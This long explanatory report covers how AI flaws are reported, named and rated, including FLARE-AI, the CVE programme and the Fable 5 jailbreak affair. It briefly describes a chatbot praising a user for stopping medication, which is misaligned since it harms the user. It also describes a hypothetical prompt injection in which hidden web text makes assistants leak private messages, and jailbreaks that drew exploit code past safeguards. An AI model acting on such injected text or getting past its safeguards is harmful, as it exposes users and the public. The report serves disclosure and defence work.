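Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to AI developers (two of them to OpenAI), and the others include CERT/CC, CISA, Mozilla's 0DIN and several incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers.

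The reporting forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security reports on Bugcrowd to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. A form with more fields doesn't always collect more information. OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 of the categories that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while the AI Incident Database's 19 cover 9.

They identified five design problems:

1. Finders often don't know which channels exist. Many AI researchers had not heard of the routes offered by OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
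2. It is hard to tell what each system accepts, and different systems classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways.
3. The forms collect different information and often omit what developers need to reproduce a flaw.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on to everyone affected, so finders have to fill in several forms.
5. Almost none of the forms explain what to do with material that is illegal to possess.

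Of the twelve, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's allow anonymous reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, recommends that suppliers consider accepting anonymous reports. CISA's own incident form did not accept them when Longpre and colleagues checked it. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it can prevent a developer from asking the reporter which settings they used. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because so many settings can change the result.

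Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

The comparison describes the forms as they were when Longpre and colleagues looked at them, mostly between July and September 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the disclosure programme they examined.

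### How FLARE-AI takes a report

Longpre and colleagues responded by building FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. It accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system, whether or not the problem counts as a security vulnerability. A report goes through four main stages.

The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. An ordinary user doesn't need to know these terms.

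The form then shows only the questions relevant to the flaw being reported. Someone reporting a possible attack is asked about the attacker's resources and aims. Those questions wouldn't make sense in a report about the chatbot that praised a user for stopping medication. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. Finders can answer "unknown" instead of guessing, for example about which model they used.

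FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can process it. Recipients can then sort reports by model or type of harm without retyping them. The system can also convert reports into formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

The finder can download the file without sending it to anyone. If the finder wants to send it, FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on the finder's answers, and the finder chooses which ones receive it. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy on its own servers.

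The short compulsory section was a compromise between security researchers, who warned that long forms would discourage reporting, and recipients, who wanted more detail. Steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers and statistical evidence are all optional, so a finder could complete every compulsory field and still leave a developer unable to reproduce the flaw, as happened with many of the software reports that Mu and colleagues studied.

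The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper includes steps to reproduce the flaw, but it gives the version only as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a name that OpenAI used for several versions, and describes the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon". The number of times the finder tried the steps and the number of times the flaw appeared would be more useful. FLARE-AI could ask for these counts whenever the finder says that the flaw appears only sometimes, without making the form longer for everyone else.

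### What has and hasn't been tested

Security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and the lack of a place to explain uploaded files, and Longpre and colleagues changed the form in response. This is evidence that experts can complete a report, but there is little evidence about whether ordinary users can. The people consulted also came mainly from North America and Europe.

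Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. Longpre and colleagues leave all three for future research. A good test would be to have people report the same flaws through different forms, then count how many of the reports independent analysts could reproduce.

The sending system is also incomplete. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public demonstration on 1 July, the system delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. It connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vulnerability reports, among others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there will review the reports and contact affected companies where warranted.

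Sending each report to more organisations could worsen the problem of poor reports, since one submission could occupy reviewers at a dozen organisations. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Longpre and colleagues don't list this feature among their main changes.

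Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a concrete first step, but stress that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), with screenshots of several dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply. More detail might have made the report easier to check, but someone at the company would still have had to read it.

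## Naming and cataloguing flaws

Once a supplier accepts a report, everyone else dealing with the flaw needs a way to refer to it. Software has CVE identifiers for this, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. No catalogue of AI flaws has anything like the same reach, partly because it is unclear what an identifier for an AI flaw should refer to.

### Who runs the CVE programme

The CVE Board approves the rules and can expel a numbering authority. MITRE runs the programme from day to day as its Secretariat, under a federal contract, and CISA is the only federal sponsor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The numbering authorities do most of the naming. There were 502 of them at the end of March 2026 and more than 530 by August, including software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies. They belong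 to a hierarchy:

- Numbering authorities assign identifiers and publish records within an approved scope, such as their own products.
- Authorities of last resort step in when no other authority's scope covers a flaw.
- Roots recruit, train and supervise the authorities beneath them.
- Top-Level Roots oversee a whole branch of the programme and coordinate the resolution of disputes within it.

For years CISA and MITRE were the only Top-Level Roots. In December 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. MITRE holds three positions in the programme, including Top-Level Root and authority of last resort.

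The most appropriate authority also gets the first chance to assign an identifier when the flaw is in a component. Under the CVE Program's rules, a supplier that is a numbering authority and finds a flaw in someone else's component must let the component's supplier decide first, if that supplier is also a numbering authority. For example, if a numbering authority builds an email assistant on an OpenAI model and finds a vulnerability in the model, OpenAI decides first whether to assign an identifier.

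Since August 2026, an authority has had to offer a way to request identifiers without terms that interfere with assigning and publishing them. An authority that doesn't can lose its first chance to assign an identifier. An AI developer that accepted reports only under a non-disclosure agreement might therefore have to let another authority assign the identifier.

### What a record contains

A CVE record must name at least one product that is affected or might be, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to at least one public source. It should also list the fixed versions and take the type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities.

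A CVE record can't be the only public source for a flaw. Another source must appear before the record or at the same time. An authority has 72 hours to publish the record after making an identifier public. If nobody discloses the flaw, the authority must reject the identifier.

NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, in a few lines. Versions before 1.2025.288.15 gave some OpenAI web pages privileged access to the browser, which an attacker could exploit to see browsing history and open or close tabs. This is enough information for users to check whether their version is affected and upgrade. Although an AI company made the product, this is an ordinary browser flaw, unrelated to how a model answers.

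### What people do with a shared name

A vulnerability scanner lists the software on a company's machines and compares it with the versions that CVE records describe as vulnerable. If it finds an old copy of Log4j, it reports CVE-2021-44228. The administrator can search for that identifier and find Apache's advisory, notices from other vendors whose products contain Log4j, and CISA's order to federal agencies. After installing the patch, the administrator runs the scanner again to check that the warning has gone. The shared identifier links the scanner's warning to the patch and the advisories, even if the people who wrote them have never spoken to each other.

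This works less well when people disagree about what to call the product. At a public CVE Program forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a software company, described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products a flaw in a shared component affects (CVE Program, 2026). Staff then have to sort out false alarms by hand. The problem would be worse for AI products, because their names are even less exact.

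A scanner also can't warn about a flaw that has no entry. CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE list is not comprehensive, and that the programme leaves some vulnerabilities out to keep the system usable.

### How disputes go up

Anyone can dispute whether a flaw is a vulnerability, whether it should have an identifier or what its record should contain. They should first try to settle the dispute with the authority, and can then start the programme's formal procedure. The authority may correct the record, merge it with another, split it in two or reject it with a public explanation. Disputes about an authority's scope go to a Root, a Top-Level Root or a council of Roots, and the Board decides any that these bodies can't resolve.

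In August 2023 the NVD rated an old bug in curl 9.8 out of 10, although curl's developers had fixed it nearly four years earlier. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, said it was not a security problem and asked MITRE to withdraw the bug's identifier. MITRE refused, because it saw a real weakness that could affect security. The NVD then cut its score to 3.3. The bug kept its identifier when its severity rating changed, but MITRE still had to consider the bug's effects to decide whether it should have an identifier.

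### What the national database adds

The NVD lists every CVE record, and its analysts at NIST add details such as severity scores and affected products, a process NIST calls enrichment. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first.

NIST aimed to enrich every record in its database until April 2026, when it abandoned that goal (NIST, 2026). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It now concentrates on the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, including those that CISA knows attackers have exploited. It keeps the rest in the database with the label "Lowest Priority", though users can ask NIST to enrich a particular record. NIST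 also moved every backlogged record from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

NIST has also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the numbering authority has already scored. For many flaws, the only score in the database will now come from the company that made the product. An AI developer that is the numbering authority for its own products would gain the same influence over how serious its flaws appear.

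### One sponsor

In April 2025 MITRE warned that federal funding for its work on CVE was about to run out. CISA extended the contract within hours. Nextgov/FCW quotes a CISA official who blamed a brief delay on a broad contracting review and said operations had continued without disruption. Despite MITRE's warning, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response branch, told a conference a year later that "Funding has never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

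Two members of Congress proposed writing the programme into law, with a 15-member board and permanent seats for CISA, NIST and the top-level authorities. In July 2026, the House Rules Committee blocked their amendment from reaching a vote. CISA saw some value in legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make the programme harder to adapt. ENISA's promotion spreads supervision more widely but does not make ENISA a second funder.

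Relying on one government for funding is risky, but public money keeps the data free. CISA says CVE data must remain openly accessible as a public good. Mozilla's 0DIN, by contrast, funds its work on AI flaws partly by selling customers tests based on findings it hasn't yet published. A free catalogue of AI flaws would need a funder, and AI developers would be an awkward choice because the catalogue would list their failures.

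### Growth, and bugs found by AI

The CVE list grew by 48,171 records in 2025. In February 2026, FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, forecast about 50,000 more for that year. By April, the analyst Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported over 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, about twice the 2025 total.

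AI tools probably explain much of the increase. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted vulnerabilities of high or critical severity reported by 21 major organisations. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI notes that people may also have been looking harder for vulnerabilities. Records were already increasing fast before the announcement, and by mid-April there were 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025.

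At the July forum, Gamblin argued that a longer CVE list doesn't mean more danger, because CVE only names flaws and more organisations are now reporting them. That is a fair point about risk, but somebody still has to process the reports, and some participants described receiving ten times as many as before. AI helped them draft records and reproduce bugs, but for most this didn't make up for the extra work of checking claims and removing duplicates. The more than 700 people who registered were probably more worried about AI than the average security worker, so the answers are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

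Duplicates are a particular problem for a naming system. Two teams with similar AI tools may find the same bug and ask different authorities for an identifier. The bug could then end up with two names, which defeats the purpose of naming it. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier.

The programme's leaders disagree about whether it can cope. Cerkovnik said in August that it would "find a way to scale" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), but Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who works at Intel, doubted that it was keeping up even then.

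### AI labs as numbering authorities

The programme has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as authorities for bugs that their models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for six months, followed by a review. It sets out who gets to name each bug:

1. If the software's supplier is a numbering authority, the lab leaves the identifier to the supplier.
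2. If the supplier's security policy names a different authority, the lab works with that authority, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
3. Otherwise, the lab tells the supplier that it can choose any authority. If none has assigned an identifier after 72 hours, the lab may do so and publish the record.

The labs must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate it, and suggest a fix where feasible. They must also consider whether the bug matters in any realistic installation, and not assign an identifier if it doesn't. The 72-hour period presumably doesn't replace the embargo, because the labs must also follow a coordinated disclosure process and avoid exposing unpatched flaws.

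Few of these discoveries have reached the CVE list, according to figures from Anthropic (2026). By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to 680 open-source projects. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629. The findings had produced 230 CVE identifiers and 503 GitHub advisories, and some findings received both. Many of the other findings are probably still under embargo, and some maintainers release a fix without an advisory.

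This work concerns flaws in conventional software, not flaws in AI. A bug that Claude finds in Firefox is a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla can name and patch it like any other. A company may therefore contribute thousands of entries to the catalogue but none about its own models' failures. Even for ordinary vulnerabilities in its own products, OpenAI's policy covers only those discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so a flaw that its security staff find during their normal work may never get an identifier.

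### How many CVEs concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVE entries published from 2021 to 2025, using AI agents in which one proposes a classification and another criticises it. The agents sorted the entries into three groups: entries unrelated to AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the software that AI systems depend on, and "adversarial" vulnerabilities, which involve attacks on AI itself. They then matched the adversarial entries to NIST's list of attacks on machine learning.

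Roughly 2,000 of the entries, or about 1.57%, concerned AI. Two thirds of these were ordinary vulnerabilities in supporting software, which fits NVIDIA's view that CVEs belong in frameworks and applications. About 670, or 0.52% of all entries, were adversarial. More of these had appeared since 2024, but some of NIST's attack categories had little coverage.

The adversarial figure is sensitive to small errors because the group is so small. If the agents had wrongly included just 0.2% of the unrelated entries, about 250 of the 670 would be mistakes. The agents could also have missed cases, especially where a record was too brief to mention AI, which would make the count too low. The figures also don't measure how common AI flaws are, because the numbering authorities exclude most jailbreaks and biased answers from the list.

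### What an entry for an AI flaw would name

A CVE entry names a particular weakness in particular products. For an AI flaw, there are at least four things an entry could name.

A prompt is the most exact way to identify a flaw, and anyone with access to the model can retest it. But changing a few words may produce a new prompt that works just as well, so the catalogue could fill with thousands of near-identical entries. Publishing the prompt for a dangerous jailbreak would also make it available to everyone.

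A **technique**, such as hiding commands in a web page, covers all those variations and shows defenders what to prepare for, but an administrator can't use it to determine whether a particular product is vulnerable. Someone also has to decide when two prompts use the same technique, which is hard when nobody knows why either works.

A **behaviour**, such as praising people for stopping their medication, is what the affected person sees. It is also the only one of these that works for failures that involve no attacker. But every model sometimes behaves badly, so the catalogue would need a threshold, and choosing which behaviours deserve an entry is part of impact governance.

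A **model version** is the closest match to what CVE records list, and a customer could in principle check which version they have. But one version may have countless flaws, and users of a hosted product often can't see which version they are using.

CVE avoids a similar problem by leaving general types of mistake to the CWE catalogue. An AI catalogue could also have two levels, with one entry for the technique or behaviour and a linked entry for each product in which someone has demonstrated it. The linked entries would need a date and a success rate, because a hosted model can change while keeping the same name.

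### Four existing catalogues

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit, already has two levels. Its "vulnerability" entries each describe a way AI systems fail, and its "reports" document individual examples. It covers ethical and performance failures as well as security, so it could include a biased CV ranker. MITRE ATLAS is organised around the techniques attackers use against AI systems. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor mainly record real-world events.

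| Catalogue | What one entry stands for | Who may submit | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | A kind of failure, or a documented example of one | Anyone, subject to review | Developers, auditors and researchers |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique, or a case study of an attack | Anyone can propose a case study, subject to review | Security teams planning tests and defences |
| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, with the reports about it | Anyone, subject to review | Researchers, journalists and policymakers |
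| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | Mainly software that collects and groups news articles | Policymakers and researchers |

The chatbot's praise for someone's decision to stop their medication could appear in AVID as a type of failure. It would not fit ATLAS, because there was no attacker. The AI Incident Database could record it if the person was harmed, and the OECD monitor would probably include it only if a newspaper covered it.

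Counts from the two incident catalogues therefore partly measure press attention. A CV ranker that treats thousands of applicants unfairly might appear as one entry, or none if no applicant finds out. A vulnerability scanner also can't use an incident entry the way it uses a CVE record, because news stories rarely give the exact model version, let alone a version that fixes the problem.

### One failure in five models

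Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make AI assistants from five companies send a user's private messages to a stranger. Each company trained its own model and runs it on its own servers. Two of the companies have since updated their assistants, and the attack no longer works on those. The attack breaches confidentiality, so it almost certainly exploits a vulnerability as CVE defines the term.

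The CVE Program's rules point to five entries. Products that share the same vulnerable code get one identifier, but if they don't share it, or it is unclear whether they do, each should get its own. The two updates support separate entries because they suggest that each company can fix its assistant without waiting for the others. If all five companies had instead built their assistants on one open model, there would be a good case for a single entry, provided that a model's weights count as code, which the rules don't settle.

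The original case could also justify a single entry. When a flaw comes from using another product's functionality or specification, and there is no secure way to use it, the authority must assign one identifier to the whole problem. Language models cannot dependably separate commands from data, so all five assistants arguably share one insecure design. But the rule better fits something like a shared protocol, whose owners can correct its specification, because nobody owns the general design of language models in that way.

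The updates wouldn't remove any entries, because a CVE record remains after the flaw is fixed. A hosted assistant may have no version number for users to check, but CVE rules allow dates instead.

The catalogue might have no entries at all if every company refused to assign an identifier, as OpenAI generally does for problems on its own servers, and no Root overruled them. If two companies assigned identifiers and three refused, the catalogue would contain two entries, and the three that refused would look safer than the two that were open about the flaw.

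A two-level catalogue would handle this better. It would have one entry for the technique and a linked entry for each of the five assistants, recording when the assistant was tested, how often the attack worked and whether it still does. For the two updated assistants, "no successes in 200 attempts" on a given date would be more accurate than "fixed", because the attack could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5% and a later update could bring the flaw back.

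Attackers could use the other three entries to find out which assistants are still vulnerable. Anthropic deals with this for software bugs by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its details. The code reveals nothing about the bug, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. An AI catalogue could do the same during an embargo. The hash would prove that the researcher had recorded the finding by a certain date, but customers would have to wait for the details to find out whether their own assistant was vulnerable.

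## Rating how severe a flaw is

After a flaw is named, people still have to decide how soon to fix it. Software security specialists have spent two decades developing severity scales to help them decide. AI developers began drafting their own scales in the summer of 2026, after a US government order about one jailbreak led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all users.

### How CVSS produces a score

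CVSS gives a software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the forum that maintains it, released version 4.0 in 2023, but NVD's analysts scored Log4Shell with version 3.1, whose arithmetic is easier to follow. In version 3.1, a rater chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and most of these values stand for a fixed number. Here are the values for Log4Shell and for the AI agent that forwards a user's inbox after reading hidden text on a web page.

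| Base metric | What the rater decides | Hijacked agent | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | Whether the attacker needs an account or other rights first | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
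| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | Required (0.62) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged | Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret data the attacker gets | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | None (0) | High (0.56) |
| Availability (A) | How much of the service the attacker can stop | None (0) | High (0.56) |

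When the scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

For the agent, impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and exploitability is 2.84. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, which is medium severity. Log4Shell has a changed scope, which requires a slightly different formula. Its total is about 10.7, so its score is capped at 10.

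CVSS gives a score of 0.0 to any flaw that has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that gets a poison recipe out of a model affects none of these, so it scores 0.0 no matter how many people the recipe could kill.

CVSS also does little to account for how often an attack works. If the hidden text hijacks one agent in ten, a rater could reasonably change the attack complexity to "high", which lowers the score to 5.3. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts would also get 5.3, because complexity has only two values.

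### From severity to risk

A CVSS base score rates a flaw without accounting for its surroundings. The same vulnerability gets the same score on a hospital's public website and on an isolated test machine. The score also doesn't change when attackers start using the flaw or when everyone has patched it. CVSS has optional metrics for these factors, but the base score is the one most people see.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on observed attacks and updates its estimates daily. If the estimates are accurate, attackers will exploit about 20 of every 1,000 flaws that have a score of 2% during that period. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) mentions a related NIST proposal, Likely Exploited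 Vulnerabilities, which estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw. Neither estimate covers how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University and CISA developed, produces a decision instead of a number. In CISA's version, an analyst uses a decision tree that asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, whether the attack would give partial or total control, and how badly it would harm the organisation's work and the public's well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from "track", which means no special action, to "act", which means repairing the flaw as soon as possible and involving senior managers. Two organisations can correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw because it may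 harm their work to different degrees.

### The directive that replaced severity deadlines

Federal agencies used to patch internet-facing systems by CVSS score, with 15 days for critical vulnerabilities and 30 for high ones. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces that rule and a later one about flaws that attackers were known to be using. Urgency now depends on four factors:

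- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)
- whether an attacker can automate the exploit
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control.

The last three closely resemble questions from SSVC. If a flaw rates as dangerous on all four, the agency has three days to repair it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Log4Shell on a public server would qualify for the three-day deadline. CISA gave agencies two weeks to repair that flaw when it added it to the catalogue on 10 December 2021.

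Most vulnerabilities are much less urgent. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA officials quoted in the article cited a Verizon report that found organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days, so a three-day deadline is demanding.

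Mondaq's legal analysis, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It points out that an agency may struggle to find out whether an exploit can be automated or how much control it gives an attacker. CISA's guidance also doesn't cover flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet added to the catalogue. According to Help Net Security, CISA acknowledges that the directive is also limited by its focus on the edge of the network, which it chose because attackers who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and weak settings.

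Very few of these systems can currently handle AI flaws. EPSS covers only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, and CISA adds a vulnerability to the KEV catalogue only if it has both a CVE identifier and a clear remedy. Most jailbreaks have neither. The kind of data EPSS uses would also be hard to collect for jailbreaks, because attempts on a hosted model are recorded mainly in its developer's private logs.

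### The Fable 5 affair

Two days after CISA issued its directive, another part of the US government had to judge how severe an AI jailbreak was without an agreed scale.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

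The government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could return to general release. That shows what the administration wanted, but not how dangerous the jailbreak was.

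Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers no ability unique to Mythos.

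This comparison is strong evidence if it holds up, because it concerns what an attacker would have gained. But Anthropic had an interest in the result and didn't report how many attempts each model needed. Confirming a flaw is also easier when the tester already knows which code contains it. Other researchers could repeat the test on the same models if they had Amazon's report.

Outside opinion mostly supported Anthropic. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and thought the government had overreacted, though it admitted knowing few specifics. In July, an independent test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation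 (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the government thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as a reason to restrict the model.

### What the repair cost

Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should therefore reach something harmless. Anthropic believes this happened with Amazon's technique, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier detects the request but doesn't remove the ability from the model.

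When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the repair probably made little difference to what an attacker could achieve.

The new classifier made work harder for ordinary programmers because it flags harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. Anthropic gave a figure for the attacks blocked but none for the extra false alarms. Even a small increase could matter. If one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique and the classifier wrongly blocks an additional 0.1% of the others, it would stop about 100 more harmless requests for each attack.

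The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after Anthropic withdrew it. CyberScoop describes an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department about new safeguards, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

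Anthropic argues that the affair showed the need for a common scale, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A scale would at least have made it obvious that somebody should test weaker models before restricting Fable 5. But testing takes time, and the model had been public for only three days. Officials may also have worried more about what a better jailbreak could get from the same underlying model than about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and scoring the first jailbreak would not have resolved that concern.

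### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores four things, which Anthropic calls axes:

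1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score if it produces expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
2. **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
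4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

If capability gain is 0, the rater scores the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the sum gives a provisional level. Raters may use their judgement to raise this level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the model had produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer had no way to stop the jailbreak soon. They could also raise it if the jailbreak became much worse in combination with another one.

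Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But the draft gives no evidence that a point for breadth multiplies the danger by as much as a point for discoverability. It also has no axis for whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, a central criterion in CISA's directive. A rater would have to raise the level afterwards to account for that.

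A jailbreak reported privately scores lower on the discoverability axis than the same jailbreak posted online, so the private report may get a slower response. The lower score also rests on the assumption that nobody else has found the technique, which a developer can't know just because the person who reported it is trustworthy.

### The same behaviour, rated twice

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the vulnerability in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would rate as severe. A jailbreak that did the same today would rate CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak's rating changes because attackers can now find the flaw without the model, while the CVSS score for Log4Shell itself is still 10.0.

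Measuring against a moving baseline focuses the rating on what a jailbreak adds. That would have been the right approach for Amazon's report, if Anthropic's tests were sound. But it also makes a developer's ratings depend on its competitors. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of the first developer's model would drop to CJS-0, even though the world would have become more dangerous.

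The baseline is hard to define, too. Anthropic counts scanners, public hacking tools and comparable AI models that people can already use. But a rival's model may also need to be jailbroken before it can find a vulnerability. If that jailbreak is easy, attackers effectively have the capability already, and a strict rater might include it in the baseline. A rater who considers only what the rival's model does with its safeguards working would find a larger gain and give a higher score.

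### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These are close to Anthropic's four axes but have simpler names. The framework also covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

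Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the framework to CVSS. The framework's scope factor seems wider than breadth in Anthropic's draft, which counted distinct uses. Kumari describes scope as how broad or powerful the newly available capability is, so raters may find it hard to separate a "powerful" scope from a large capability gain.

The framework now belongs to a group of competitors instead of one company, which may be the most important change. The Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December.

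### Two scales that measure something else

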